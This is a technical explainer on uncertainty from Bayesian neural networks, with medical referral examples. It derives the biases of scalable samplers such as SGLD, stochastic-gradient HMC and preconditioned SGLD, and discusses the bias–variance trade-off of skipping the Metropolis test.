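# Uncertainty from Bayesian neural networks: how far biased, scalable samplers can be trusted

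## What a Bayesian neural network is and why its uncertainty is wanted

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights, the adjustable numbers that training sets, while an ordinary network has a single value for each weight. To make a prediction, one draws many networks from the distribution, runs them on the same input and averages their outputs. The more the outputs disagree, the less certain the prediction. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) traces the approach to David MacKay in 1992 and Radford Neal in 1995. Computation has been the obstacle ever since, because nobody can calculate the distribution exactly for a large network, and the algorithms fast enough to approximate it converge to one that is somewhat wrong.

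Uncertainty matters most when someone must either act on a prediction or ask for help. Sarah Verboom and colleagues at Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands tested this choice on 41,469 past breast-screening exams, according to *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a release from the Radiological Society of North America. Their software gave each exam a probability of cancer and a measure of that probability's uncertainty. They used the software's verdict when the uncertainty was low; otherwise two radiologists read the exam as usual. They set the thresholds on half the data and tested the rule on the other half. The software decided 38% of exams alone. Screening this way found 6.6 cancers per thousand exams, against 6.7 for standard double reading, and called back almost the same number of women. It would have missed one cancer that the radiologists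 had found, in an exam that the software had marked as certain.

A rule that refers the least certain cases to a doctor depends on how good the uncertainty estimates are. Band, Rudner and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*, trained networks on American retina scans to detect an eye disease that can lead to blindness, then simulated this kind of referral. With an ordinary network, referring half of the American test scans raised accuracy on the rest from 88.6% to 95.9%. On scans from India, taken from different patients with different equipment, referring half raised accuracy only from 86.2% to 87.6%. A hospital that checked only the usual diagnostic score, which measures how well the network ranks diseased eyes above healthy ones, would have missed the problem, because that score was higher on the Indian scans than on the American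 ones.

### From a prior to a prediction

*Bayesian Neural Networks* (Charnock, Perreault-Levasseur and Lanusse, 2020) introduces the reasoning with dice. Ten dice lie on a table, nine showing one and the other showing six. If the dice are fair, the chance of that result is 0.000017%. If every die lands on one 90% of the time and on six otherwise, the chance is more than 38%. If nine of the dice can only land on one and the tenth only on six, the result is certain. Anyone who uses maximum likelihood, which picks the best-fitting explanation, must conclude with certainty that the dice are rigged in this last way.

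Bayes' rule adds what one believed before the throw. Suppose that only the fair dice and the 90% dice are in play, and that one gave the 90% dice a chance of one in a thousand beforehand. The result is over two million times likelier with them than with fair dice, so the odds afterwards are about 2,300 to 1 in their favour. For a neural network the same rule reads

$$p(\theta \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid \theta)\, p(\theta)}{p(D)},$$

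where $\theta$ is the full list of weights and $D$ is the training data. The prior, $p(\theta)$, expresses which weights are plausible before any data arrive; a common choice is a bell curve around zero for each weight. The likelihood, $p(D \mid \theta)$, is the probability that a network with weights $\theta$ gives to the training labels, which for independent examples is the product of its probabilities for the correct answers. The posterior, $p(\theta \mid D)$, combines the two. The denominator $p(D)$, known as the evidence, is the average of the likelihood over the whole prior, and it makes the posterior add up to one.

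Ordinary training with weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, amounts to searching for the most probable weights under the posterior, because the penalty acts as a Gaussian prior. It keeps only those weights and ignores the rest of the posterior.

A Bayesian network keeps the rest by averaging over it. For a new input $x^*$ with unknown label $y^*$, the predictive distribution is

$$p(y^* \mid x^*, D) = \int p(y^* \mid x^*, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid D)\, d\theta \;\approx\; \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} p(y^* \mid x^*, \theta^{(s)}),$$

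where $\theta^{(1)}, \dots, \theta^{(S)}$ are weight settings drawn from the posterior. The draws already fall on plausible settings more often than on implausible ones, so a plain average is enough, and more draws reduce its random error.

### Three networks and one scan

Suppose that three networks drawn from a posterior give a scan probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.10 of being benign. The predictive probability is their average, 0.65. Entropy converts this into an amount of uncertainty. For a yes-or-no question with probability $p$ it is $-p \ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)$, which is zero when the answer is certain and reaches its maximum of 0.69 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms) at even odds. At $p = 0.65$ the entropy is 0.647 nats, close to the maximum. (That both numbers round to 0.65 is a coincidence.)

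Researchers commonly split this total into two parts. The entropies of the three networks taken separately are 0.20, 0.33 and 0.33, and their average, 0.283, is the aleatoric part. This uncertainty would remain even if we knew the right weights, because the data are noisy. The remaining 0.36 is the epistemic part, which comes from not knowing which weights are right. It is the mutual information between the label and the weights, or how much we would expect to learn about one by finding out the other. Hüllermeier and Waegeman's *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) illustrates the difference with weather forecasts. A forecaster may know that rain has an even chance, or may estimate the chance at 20% from little data and have little confidence in the estimate. More data would help only in the second case.

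Suppose instead that all three networks had given 0.65. The average and the total entropy would be the same, but the epistemic part would be zero, and collecting more training scans would not reduce the uncertainty. A single network cannot distinguish these two cases, because its epistemic part is always zero. If a clinic had trained only the network that gave 0.95, it would see an entropy of 0.20, and the scan would look like a clear case.

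The difference can change whether the patient is referred. In retinopathy, as *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) points out, a missed case can do irreversible harm, while a false alarm leads only to a follow-up exam. If a miss is ten times as bad as a needless referral, referral is the better choice whenever the probability of disease exceeds one in eleven, about 9%. The patient would therefore be referred based on the average of the three networks, which gives a 35% probability of disease, but not based on the network with the output of 0.95, which gives 5%.

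Wimmer and colleagues criticize the entropy split in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022). One complaint, which *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) repeats, is that mutual information is not largest under complete ignorance, where one would expect epistemic uncertainty to peak. The 2026 paper splits the variance instead. In the example, the variance of the label (1 for benign, 0 for diseased) is 0.228, of which 0.076 is aleatoric and 0.152 epistemic, so the epistemic share is two thirds, compared with a little over half under the entropy split.

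Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, make the choice of uncertainty measure less arbitrary by starting from a decision and its loss. They define uncertainty as the expected loss of the best available action. Squared error then gives variance, and a loss equal to the negative log of the stated probability gives entropy. They also warn that the two parts of the entropy only estimate how much uncertainty unlimited further data would leave and how much it would remove. Even in toy models with exact inference, those estimates were poor when there was little data.

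### What the uncertainty is for, and its cheaper rivals

Total uncertainty is the natural basis for deciding whether to refer a case or decline to answer. Band and colleagues use it because noise in the scan and uncertainty about the weights can both lead to a wrong diagnosis.

The epistemic part can help spot unfamiliar inputs, such as a scan from a new type of camera. Networks that all fit the training data need not agree far away from it, so disagreement can serve as a warning. The epistemic part can also guide what to measure or label next. In this setting it is called the BALD score (Bayesian active learning by disagreement), and a researcher asks for labels where the score is high. In experiments by Bickford Smith and colleagues, this led to better models than asking for labels where total entropy was high, even though BALD was the worse estimate of how far uncertainty would eventually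 fall. Their explanation is that BALD tracks how much the next label will reveal about the weights, which is what matters when labels arrive a few at a time.

Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position: The Time for Sampling Is Now!*, estimate that prediction with current sampled networks can be up to a thousand times as computationally demanding as with a single plain network, even when many processors share the work. Three less demanding methods compete with sampling.

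The option that needs the least compute is to recalibrate a single network. A network is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about nine in ten scans given a 90% chance of being benign are benign. Large networks are often overconfident, and temperature scaling corrects this by dividing the network's log-odds by a single number, the temperature, fitted on held-out data. (Samplers also have a temperature, but it changes the posterior rather than the outputs.) With a temperature of 3, an output of 0.95 becomes 0.73 and one of 0.90 becomes 0.68. The cases stay in the same order, so the same ones go to a human first. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of language models that moderate content, fitting one temperature cut calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6 but did not change the error rate among the cases left to the machine at any given share of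 referrals. Recalibration also does not show whether an input is unfamiliar.

A deep ensemble goes further by averaging the predictions of several networks, usually five, that are trained separately from different random starting weights. The compute required grows in proportion to the number of networks. Gillis and Trappenberg describe deep ensembles as the de facto gold standard, though their lead narrows once each member is well calibrated. The usual explanation for their success is that separate training runs end in quite different regions of weight space, whereas many Bayesian approximations that use little compute stay around one solution. The arithmetic in the three-network example above would be the same for an ensemble. Except in special cases, however, there is no reason to think that an ensemble's members appear in the proportions that Bayes' rule requires. Published comparisons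 disagree on whether correct proportions improve predictions.

Conformal prediction returns a set of labels instead of a probability. In a simple version, one takes 99 held-out scans with known diagnoses and scores each by one minus the probability that the model gave to the true label. For a target of 90%, the cut-off is the 90th smallest of those scores, and the set for a new scan contains every label that scores no higher than the cut-off. A set containing only "benign" is a clear answer, while a set containing both labels means that the model cannot tell which is right. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas, 2026) explains the guarantee that the set contains the true label with probability at least 90%, however poor the model, provided that the old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. This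 condition fails when the new scans come from a different country.

The guarantee is also an average over patients, so a method could meet it by being right for nearly all of the easy cases and wrong for many of the hard ones. Tibshirani and colleagues prove that a method that assumes nothing about the data cannot avoid this gap. If inputs never exactly repeat, a method that guaranteed 90% coverage for each input would produce sets at least as large, on average, as those from randomly returning every possible label 90% of the time and no label otherwise. For numerical outcomes, the sets would be infinitely large on average. Assumptions make statements about individual cases possible. Linear regression, for instance, has valid intervals at each input if its noise model is right. A Bayesian network also makes a statement about the individual scan, which relies on the assumptions in its prior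 and likelihood. If the posterior is only approximate, the approximation adds further error.

### Why a large network needs a sampler

The hard part is calculating $p(D)$, the average of the likelihood over every possible setting of the weights. A modest image classifier such as ResNet-18 has 11.2 million weights, so a grid with only ten values per weight would need a number of points with more than eleven million digits. For simple models, algebra gives the answer without a grid, but *VERaiPHY* (2026), a guide to validating AI methods in physics, notes that the posterior of a modern network is high-dimensional and nonlinear, so algebra doesn't work for it either.

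Some methods replace the posterior with a simpler shape. Variational inference, for example, often gives each weight its own independent bell curve and adjusts the curves until they fit as well as they can. A sampler makes no such assumption about the shape. It exploits the logarithm of Bayes' rule:

$$\ln p(\theta \mid D) = \ln p(D \mid \theta) + \ln p(\theta) - \ln p(D).$$

The last term does not depend on $\theta$, so it drops out of the slope of the log posterior and cancels in any comparison of two weight settings. The sampler needs only these slopes and comparisons. It starts from some weight setting, takes many small steps that combine movement towards higher posterior probability with random movement, and records networks along the way. Statisticians call this family of algorithms Markov chain Monte Carlo, and a single run a chain. A correctly built chain that runs for long enough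 visits each region of weight space in proportion to its posterior probability.

Neither condition is easy to meet for a large network. The fast versions take shortcuts, such as estimating each slope from a small random part of the data, which change the distribution the chain settles on. Sommer and Rügamer argue strongly for sampling, but they accept that nobody can guarantee that the chain will converge for a large network in a realistic amount of computing time. They regard sampling as another approximate method, but a better one than the alternatives.

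### Two standards for an approximate posterior

Since the true posterior cannot be computed exactly, most researchers judge a sampler by its predictions on held-out data. Calibration alone is too weak a test of those predictions. In the American retina data, 19.2% of the test scans showed sight-threatening disease, so a model that gave every scan a 19.2% chance of disease would be perfectly calibrated but no help in choosing which patients to refer.

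The log predictive density, a more demanding measure, is the average, over held-out cases, of the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true answer. Higher is better, though many papers report its negative, the negative log-likelihood. If the scan in the example turns out to be benign, the averaged prediction of 0.65 scores $\ln 0.65 = -0.43$, and the confident network with 0.95 does better at $-0.05$. If the scan is diseased, the averaged prediction scores $-1.05$ and the confident network $-3.00$. A forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probabilities he or she actually believes.

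Log predictive density also rewards averaging itself. Scored separately, the three networks average $-0.82$ if the scan is benign and $-1.80$ if it is diseased, and the combined prediction scores higher than that average in either case. The same holds for any collection of networks that disagree, because the logarithm curves downwards. A sampler can therefore score better than a typical single network even if its samples are far from the posterior.

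*Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?* (Deshpande, Ghosh and colleagues, 2022) shows that some overly wide approximations scored higher than the exact posterior, even in a small linear regression with a correctly specified model. The score on held-out data measures how close the predictions are to the process that generates the data. The exact posterior's predictions may themselves be some way from that process, because data are few or the model is wrong, and an inaccurate approximation can happen to be closer.

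An approximate posterior can be judged by how close it is to the true posterior or by how useful its predictions are. A hospital that refers scans mainly needs useful predictions, and it can test for them on its own patients. A scientist who publishes an error bar as the consequence of a stated prior and a given dataset needs the approximation to be close to the true posterior, and a good score on held-out data does not establish that.

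## Where the bias of a scalable sampler comes from

The basic scalable sampler, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), takes two shortcuts. It estimates each gradient from a small part of the data, and it takes steps of finite size without testing whether to accept each one. Welling and Teh (2011) introduced SGLD in *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* as a small change to how people already trained networks.

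### One SGLD update

At each step, SGLD changes the weights as follows:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \frac{\epsilon}{2}\left(\nabla \ln p(\theta_t) + \frac{N}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla \ln p(y_i \mid x_i, \theta_t)\right) + \eta_t, \qquad \eta_t \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \epsilon).$$

The large bracket estimates the gradient of the log posterior, which is its slope with respect to each weight. The first part comes from the prior, and the second comes from a minibatch of $n$ training examples drawn at random from all $N$. The factor $N/n$ scales the minibatch up to represent the whole dataset. With 50,000 examples and minibatches of 100, each example in the batch counts 500 times. The estimate is correct on average, but each one has a random error with variance $V$.

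The update moves the weights towards higher posterior probability by half the step size $\epsilon$ times the estimated gradient. It then adds random noise $\eta_t$, drawn separately for each weight from a normal distribution with variance $\epsilon$. Without this noise, the formula is stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, which is used to find one good setting of the weights. The noise keeps pushing the weights away from good settings, while the gradient pulls them back. In the limit of infinitely small steps and exact gradients, these two effects balance exactly and the chain converges to the posterior.

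Welling and Teh therefore shrink the step size $\epsilon$ towards zero during the run. The injected noise has variance $\epsilon$, while the minibatch error contributes variance $\epsilon^2 V/4$, which falls faster. If $V$ is 25, a step size of 0.1 gives an injected variance of 0.1 and a minibatch variance of 0.0625. At a step size of 0.001, the injected variance is 160 times the minibatch variance. But a chain with tiny steps barely moves, and most applications instead use a constant step size, so the bias never goes away.

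### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and the Metropolis test

Older samplers avoid this bias by checking their moves. The best known of them for neural networks is Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which Neal (2011), in *MCMC using Hamiltonian dynamics*, explains with a puck sliding without friction over a surface of varying height. The puck's position is the current setting of the weights. The height of the surface, or potential energy, is

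$$U(\theta) = -\ln p(\theta) - \sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(y_i \mid x_i, \theta),$$

so probable weights lie in the valleys. Each iteration gives the puck a random momentum, simulates its motion for a number of small steps, and proposes the place where it ends up as the next sample. Because the puck keeps its direction for many steps, it can travel much further than a random walk of the same number of steps.

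A frictionless puck conserves its total energy $H$, the potential energy plus the energy of motion. A simulation in finite steps does so only approximately. The Metropolis test uses the discrepancy to decide whether to accept the proposal, with probability

$$\min\left(1,\; e^{H_{\text{start}} - H_{\text{end}}}\right).$$

If the test rejects the proposal, the chain stays where it was and counts the old weights again. In one of Neal's examples, 25 simulated steps raised the energy by 0.41, so the chance of acceptance was $e^{-0.41}$, or 66%. With this rule, a chain that already follows the posterior moves from any region A to any region B exactly as often as from B to A, so it keeps following the posterior. A poorly chosen step size leads to more rejections and wasted computation, but the chain still converges to the posterior.

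The test compares $U$ at two settings of the weights, and $U$ is a sum over all $N$ training examples. This adds little computation for a sampler that already computes its gradients on the full dataset, but it would cancel the saving from using minibatches. With 50,000 examples and minibatches of 100, one test would process as much data as 500 updates. Estimating the energy difference from a minibatch would avoid this computation but introduce bias, because the test takes the exponential of the difference, and the exponential of a noisy estimate is biased even if the estimate is unbiased. Nemeth and Fearnhead (2019), in *Stochastic gradient Markov chain Monte Carlo*, list several tests that use part of the data, which they describe as trading accuracy for speed.

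Testing less often does not help much either. Chen, Fox and Guestrin (2014), in *Stochastic Gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo*, point out that in a long run on noisy gradients the energy drifts so far that the test rejects most proposals. They add that SGLD has a more basic problem, because a valid test also needs the probability of making the same move in reverse, which nobody can compute when the moves depend on random minibatches. Betancourt (2015), in *The Fundamental Incompatibility of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and Data Subsampling*, argues that minibatches also ruin the long, directed paths that make HMC efficient.

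### Four sources of error

Discretisation bias comes from moving in finite steps without a Metropolis test. Each step follows the slope at its starting point, even though the slope changes along the way, so the chain overshoots. The sampled distribution is usually too wide.

Gradient-noise bias comes from the random errors in minibatch gradients. These errors add to the injected noise, which is already the right size, so they also make the sampled distribution too wide.

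Exploration error usually has the opposite sign and makes epistemic uncertainty look too small. A chain that starts at a good setting and runs too briefly explores only the area around that setting, and a chain that never leaves one region misses the others. The sampled networks then agree more than draws from the whole posterior would.

Altering the target distribution can widen or narrow it. Some alterations are deliberate, such as sampling at a temperature below 1, which narrows the distribution. Others are accidental, including an important one in the adaptive samplers discussed below.

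Running the chain for longer reduces only the exploration error and the Monte Carlo variance. The other three errors make up the asymptotic bias. These signs describe the spread of the weights. A wider spread usually makes predictions disagree more, by an amount that depends on the network and the input.

### The bias of SGLD on a Gaussian

For a single weight with a Gaussian posterior, the asymptotic bias of SGLD has an exact formula. Let the posterior have mean zero and variance $s$. The slope of its logarithm at $\theta$ is $-\theta/s$, so the update becomes

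$$\theta_{t+1} = \left(1 - \frac{\epsilon}{2s}\right)\theta_t + \frac{\epsilon}{2}\,\xi_t + \eta_t,$$

where $\xi_t$ is the minibatch error, with variance $V$. The three terms are independent, so their variances add. If $v_t$ is the variance of $\theta_t$, then

$$v_{t+1} = \left(1 - \frac{\epsilon}{2s}\right)^2 v_t + \frac{\epsilon^2 V}{4} + \epsilon.$$

The chain has settled when the variance no longer changes. Setting $v_{t+1} = v_t = v$ and collecting the terms in $v$ gives

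$$v \cdot \frac{\epsilon}{s}\left(1 - \frac{\epsilon}{4s}\right) = \epsilon\left(1 + \frac{\epsilon V}{4}\right), \qquad\text{so}\qquad v = s\;\frac{1 + \epsilon V/4}{1 - \epsilon/(4s)}.$$

The denominator gives the discretisation bias and the numerator gives the gradient-noise bias, and both make $v$ larger than $s$. If the step size reaches $4s$, the chain's swings grow without limit. Nemeth and Fearnhead derive the same result for two weights, though their $V$ is a quarter of the one here.

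When $s = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the chain settles at a variance of 1.03 with exact gradients ($V = 0$), 1.28 with $V = 10$, and 1.67 with $V = 25$. Finite steps account for only 0.03 of the 0.67 excess at $V = 25$. The mean is correct in all three cases. For non-Gaussian posteriors the mean can be wrong too, although Nemeth and Fearnhead expect it to be more accurate than the variance.

The same recursion also shows exploration error. Suppose that many chains all start at zero, the peak of the posterior. Each step multiplies the distance from the final variance by $0.95^2$, so after 10 steps the variance has reached 64% of its final value. With exact gradients that is 0.66, compared with a true value of 1. With $V = 25$ it is 1.07, which is close to the true value only because the errors from stopping early and from noisy gradients nearly cancel. Reducing the step size to 0.001 would remove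 almost all of the asymptotic bias, but the chains would then need about 1,000 steps instead of 10 to reach 64% of their final variance.

If $V$ is known, the sampler can correct for minibatch noise by injecting less noise of its own. Cutting the variance of $\eta_t$ from $\epsilon$ to $\epsilon(1 - \epsilon V/4)$ makes the total noise correct. In the example with $V = 25$, the injected noise would fall to 37.5% of its usual variance. Above $V = 40$ the correction fails because the minibatch noise alone is too large. For a real network, $V$ is a huge matrix that varies with the weights, and Nemeth and Fearnhead call estimating it well enough an open problem.

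### Why more data can make the bias worse

The minibatch error grows with dataset size because the update scales each example's gradient by $N/n$. Welling and Teh show that the variance of this error, $V$, is proportional to $N^2/n$, so doubling the dataset quadruples $V$, while doubling the minibatch only halves it.

The posterior, meanwhile, gets narrower as data accumulate. Consider estimating the mean of $N$ measurements whose noise has variance 1, with a flat prior. The posterior variance is $1/N$, and for minibatches drawn with replacement $V$ is $N^2/n$. A common choice is to make the step size proportional to $1/N$, which keeps it in proportion to the posterior variance. With a step size of $0.1/N$ and minibatches of 100, the formula gives:

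| Measurements | Posterior variance (millionths) | SGLD variance (millionths) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,282 | 1.28 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 359 | 3.6 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 267 | 26.7 |

The discretisation bias is the same in every row, but the gradient-noise bias grows in proportion to $N$. The SGLD variance therefore levels off at about 256 millionths while the true variance keeps shrinking. With a hundred times as much data, the error bars would be about half as wide, when they should be a tenth as wide.

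Brosse, Moulines and Durmus (2018), in *The promises and pitfalls of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, prove that this happens more generally for posteriors with a single peak. With step sizes of order $1/N$, SGLD's limiting distribution comes to resemble that of plain stochastic gradient descent, and the injected noise has little effect. They also measured the gradient variance in a logistic regression on a standard dataset, with 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and found that it grew as $N^2$.

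Larger minibatches and smaller steps both reduce the bias. In the last row of the table, the ratio would return to about 1.28 with minibatches of 10,000, or with minibatches of 100 and steps a hundred times smaller. Either way, the chain has to process about a hundred times as much data to travel the same distance. Welling and Teh write in their original paper that the method is "not a silver bullet", because at a step size small enough for accurate sampling, crossing the posterior takes on the order of $N/n$ steps, or roughly one pass through the whole dataset.

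Control variates can reduce the gradient noise without this drawback. One first finds a good setting of the weights and computes the full-data gradient there once. Each minibatch then estimates only the difference between the gradients at the current weights and at that reference point. Near the reference point the differences are small, and $V$ grows in proportion to $N$ instead of $N^2$, as measurements by Brosse and colleagues also confirmed. Far from it, Nemeth and Fearnhead warn, the noise can be worse than with plain minibatches. This is a serious limitation for a network whose posterior has many separate regions.

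### What momentum changes

Momentum helps a chain to explore, but Chen and colleagues show that HMC fails if it uses minibatch gradients and skips the accept-reject test. They compare the gradient noise to a random wind blowing on the puck. Nothing removes the energy that the wind adds, so the puck climbs ever higher and the distribution spreads out towards a uniform one. This happens even with infinitely small steps if the noise keeps its strength.

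Their remedy is friction. If the friction removes energy at the rate at which the noise supplies it, the posterior is again the distribution on which the chain settles. To get the balance exactly right one must know $V$, as with the correction to SGLD. Chen and colleagues suggest adding friction of a chosen strength $C$, together with injected noise to match it. If the user makes no allowance for the gradient noise, some bias remains. For a puck of mass 1, a step size $h$ and gradient noise of the same variance everywhere, the sampler behaves as if the temperature were

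$$1 + \frac{hV}{2C}$$

instead of 1, apart from discretisation bias. For a Gaussian posterior, this is the factor by which the variance is too large. With $h = 0.01$ and $V = 25$, friction of 0.5 gives a variance 25% too large, and friction of 5 gives one 2.5% too large. But stronger friction also stops the puck sooner, so the chain explores more slowly. At a friction of $1/h$ the momentum no longer carries over from step to step. The method is then SGLD with $\epsilon = 2h^2$, and the factor becomes the familiar $1 + \epsilon V/4$.

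The bias also depends on the order of the minibatches. In accurate simulations with momentum, the bias is proportional to the square of the step size if the gradients are exact, so halving the step cuts it to a quarter. If each step uses a fresh random minibatch, the bias is proportional to the step size, so halving the step only halves it. In *Sampling from Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors with Symmetric Minibatch Splitting Langevin Dynamics*, Paulin, Whalley and colleagues (2025) go through all the minibatches in one order and then in reverse. This cancels much of the error and makes the bias proportional to the square of the step size again. They use the method to sample around individual peaks of a network's posterior, so it leaves open how to represent the rest.

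### Preconditioning and the missing correction term

The posterior variances of a network's weights can differ enormously. If one weight has a variance of 1 and another a variance of 0.0001, SGLD is stable only when the step size is below 0.0004, four times the smaller variance. Near this limit, the influence of the first weight's starting value takes about 5,000 steps to fade. Preconditioning adapts the step size to each weight by multiplying the gradient by a matrix $M$ and drawing the injected noise with variance $\epsilon M$. If $M$ stays constant throughout the run, this is equivalent to measuring the weights in different units, and the target distribution does not change.

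Modern training methods such as Adam go further and adjust the steps as they go, taking larger ones where recent gradients have been small. A sampler that does the same has a matrix $G(\theta)$ that depends on its position, and this changes the target. Rensmeyer and Niggemann (2024), in *On the Convergence of Locally Adaptive and Scalable Diffusion-Based Sampling Methods*, give the intuition: if the step size doubles in some region, the chain crosses the region faster and spends only about half as much time there. In one dimension, a sampler that ignores this effect settles on a distribution proportional to

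$$\frac{p(\theta \mid D)}{G(\theta)}.$$

This holds even with the full dataset and infinitely small steps, so the bias comes from a change in the target distribution, which smaller steps or larger minibatches cannot remove.

The distortion can be large. Preconditioned SGLD, the most popular of these methods, sets $G$ to one divided by the size of the gradient, apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero. If the posterior is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, the gradient has size $|\theta|$, so without that constant the sampler converges to a distribution proportional to $|\theta|\,e^{-\theta^2/2}$. This distribution has variance 2 and two peaks, at $-1$ and $1$, and its density is zero at the centre, where the true posterior peaks.

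To avoid this, the update needs an extra push, which for weight $i$ is half the step size times

$$\Gamma_i(\theta) = \sum_j \frac{\partial G_{ij}(\theta)}{\partial \theta_j}.$$

Because $G$ already contains gradients, $\Gamma$ requires second derivatives of the network, which roughly doubles the time and memory for each step. Preconditioned SGLD and similar methods omit $\Gamma$ on the grounds that it is negligible. They compute $G$ from a running average of squared gradients, in which the current gradient has a weight of only $1 - \alpha$, with $\alpha$ close to 1, so $\Gamma$ calculated from that average looks tiny. Rensmeyer and Niggemann reply that when steps are very small, the recent gradients are all nearly equal to the current one, so the average, and therefore $G$, depends on the chain's current position. The calculation then includes only a fraction $1 - \alpha$ of the $\Gamma$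 that the chain needs.

Their result applies in the limit of small steps. If the chain crosses much of the posterior within the memory of the running average, $G$ changes less and the distortion is probably milder, but steps that large increase the discretisation bias. How much the missing term matters for a particular sampler therefore has to be determined partly by experiment.

*Adaptive Stepsizing for Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Rajpal, Leimkuhler and Jiang, 2025) avoids the correction term by adapting one step size for the whole network. The sampler takes smaller steps where the gradient is large, and weights each sample by its step size to make up for the chain spending less time in regions where it moves fast. The ordinary discretisation and gradient-noise biases remain. A single step size also cannot help with weights of very different scales,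 which was the original reason for preconditioning.

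## What theory proves about the size of the bias

When the posterior is Gaussian, a short formula gives the exact bias of SGLD. For other posteriors, mathematicians can usually prove only an upper limit on the bias, under conditions that neural networks seldom meet. Where those conditions hold, biased samplers compare better with unbiased ones than one might expect, because removing all of the bias increases random error for the same amount of computation.

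### Trading bias for variance

Suppose that a chain of $K$ steps estimates an average over the posterior, such as the probability that a scan is benign. Over many repeated runs, the average squared error of the estimate is

$$\text{squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

The Metropolis test removes the asymptotic bias but raises the variance, because the chain counts the same weights again after every rejection and has to take short steps to keep rejections rare. Robnik, Cohn-Gordon and Seljak (*Practical and Scalable Hamiltonian Monte Carlo Without the Metropolis Test*, 2026) argue that a user with limited computing time should minimise the total error from bias and variance, which often means leaving the test out.

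The rule for how much bias to accept comes from minimizing the expected squared error, which is the squared bias plus the variance. If the sampler uses exact gradients and simulates the motion accurately, its bias is proportional to the square of the step size $h$, so the squared bias is $Ah^4$ for some constant $A$. With the number of steps fixed, longer steps make the samples less alike, so the variance is roughly $B/h$ for some constant $B$. The sum $Ah^4 + B/h$ is smallest when $4Ah^4 = B/h$, where the variance is four times the squared bias. The squared bias should therefore be one fifth of the squared error that the user will tolerate. A tolerated error of 10% allows a bias of 4.5% and a random error of 8.9%. Reaching that tolerance takes 125 independent samples with the biased sampler and 100 with an unbiased one, whose random error can be the full 10%. The biased sampler is therefore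 more efficient if it can produce 125 independent samples with less computation than the unbiased one needs for 100.

The biased sampler's advantage shrinks as the user asks for more accuracy. With the best step size for each run length, its error after $K$ steps falls as $K^{-2/5}$, while that of an unbiased sampler falls as $K^{-1/2}$. Cutting the error to a tenth therefore takes 316 times as many steps with the biased sampler and 100 times as many with the unbiased one. Users of Bayesian neural networks rarely need such accuracy. They store perhaps a hundred networks, and even if these were independent draws, the random error in the mean would be a tenth of the posterior's standard deviation.

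Robnik and colleagues also leave exploration error out of the calculation, because one can discard the early samples of a long enough chain. If a network's posterior has many separate regions, even the longest practical chain may be too short, and exploration error can then exceed both of the other terms.

### Why the test becomes more expensive in high dimension

The Metropolis test uses the change in total energy, to which every weight contributes. If the $d$ weights are independent under the posterior and the step size is $h$, each weight contributes an energy error of typical size $h^2$ over one simulated path. These errors differ in sign and partly cancel, so their sum has typical size $h^2\sqrt{d}$. The test accepts a reasonable share of proposals only if this sum stays near 1, so $h$ must shrink as $d^{-1/4}$, and a path of given length takes $d^{1/4}$ times as many gradient calls.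 Going from 1,000 weights to the 11.2 million of a ResNet-18 would require about ten times as many gradient calls per path.

Without the test, each weight moves independently of the others, so the bias in its distribution doesn't depend on how many there are. Robnik and colleagues checked this on two artificial posteriors, one made of many independent copies of a Gaussian and the other of many independent copies of a banana-shaped distribution. They counted the gradient calls needed to estimate the average square of one coordinate to within 10%. That number grew as $d^{1/4}$ for the adjusted samplers, which use the test, and stayed constant for the unadjusted ones.

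A user could also choose the step size that gives a good acceptance rate and then skip the test. Robnik and colleagues point out that this wastes computation in high dimensions, because the step is so short that the bias is far smaller than the random error.

### Estimating the bias from the energy error

An unadjusted sampler therefore needs another way to choose its step size. Robnik and colleagues use the energy error of single steps, which the sampler can calculate with almost no extra computation. They divide the variance of this error along the chain by the number of dimensions to get a quantity $E$.

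For a Gaussian posterior, they prove a relation between $E$ and the bias. In a direction where the true variance is $\sigma^2$, the sampler settles on $\sigma^2/(1 - h^2/4\sigma^2)$, the formula for SGLD with exact gradients and a step size of $h^2$. Let $b$ be the relative error of these variances, as a root mean square over all directions. Then

$$\frac{4b^3}{(1+b)^2} \le E,$$

provided that $E$ is below 0.397. The two sides are equal when all directions have the same variance. For example, with $\sigma = 1$ and $h = 0.4$, the sampler's variances are 4.2% too large, and $E$ is 0.00027. When the variances differ, the true bias is smaller than the limit. A user who will tolerate an error of 10% needs $b$ below 4.5% and so aims for an $E$ of about 0.0003. For an error of 1%, the target is about a thousand times smaller. Since $E$ grows as the sixth power of the step size, this means steps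 about a third as long.

Tuning takes little time because successive energy errors are almost uncorrelated and the estimate of $E$ settles within a few tens of steps. However, the limit applies only to an average. Suppose a posterior has 10,000 directions, one so narrow that $h^2/\sigma^2 = 3$ and the rest very wide. The sampler's variance in the narrow direction is four times too large, but $b$ is only 3%.

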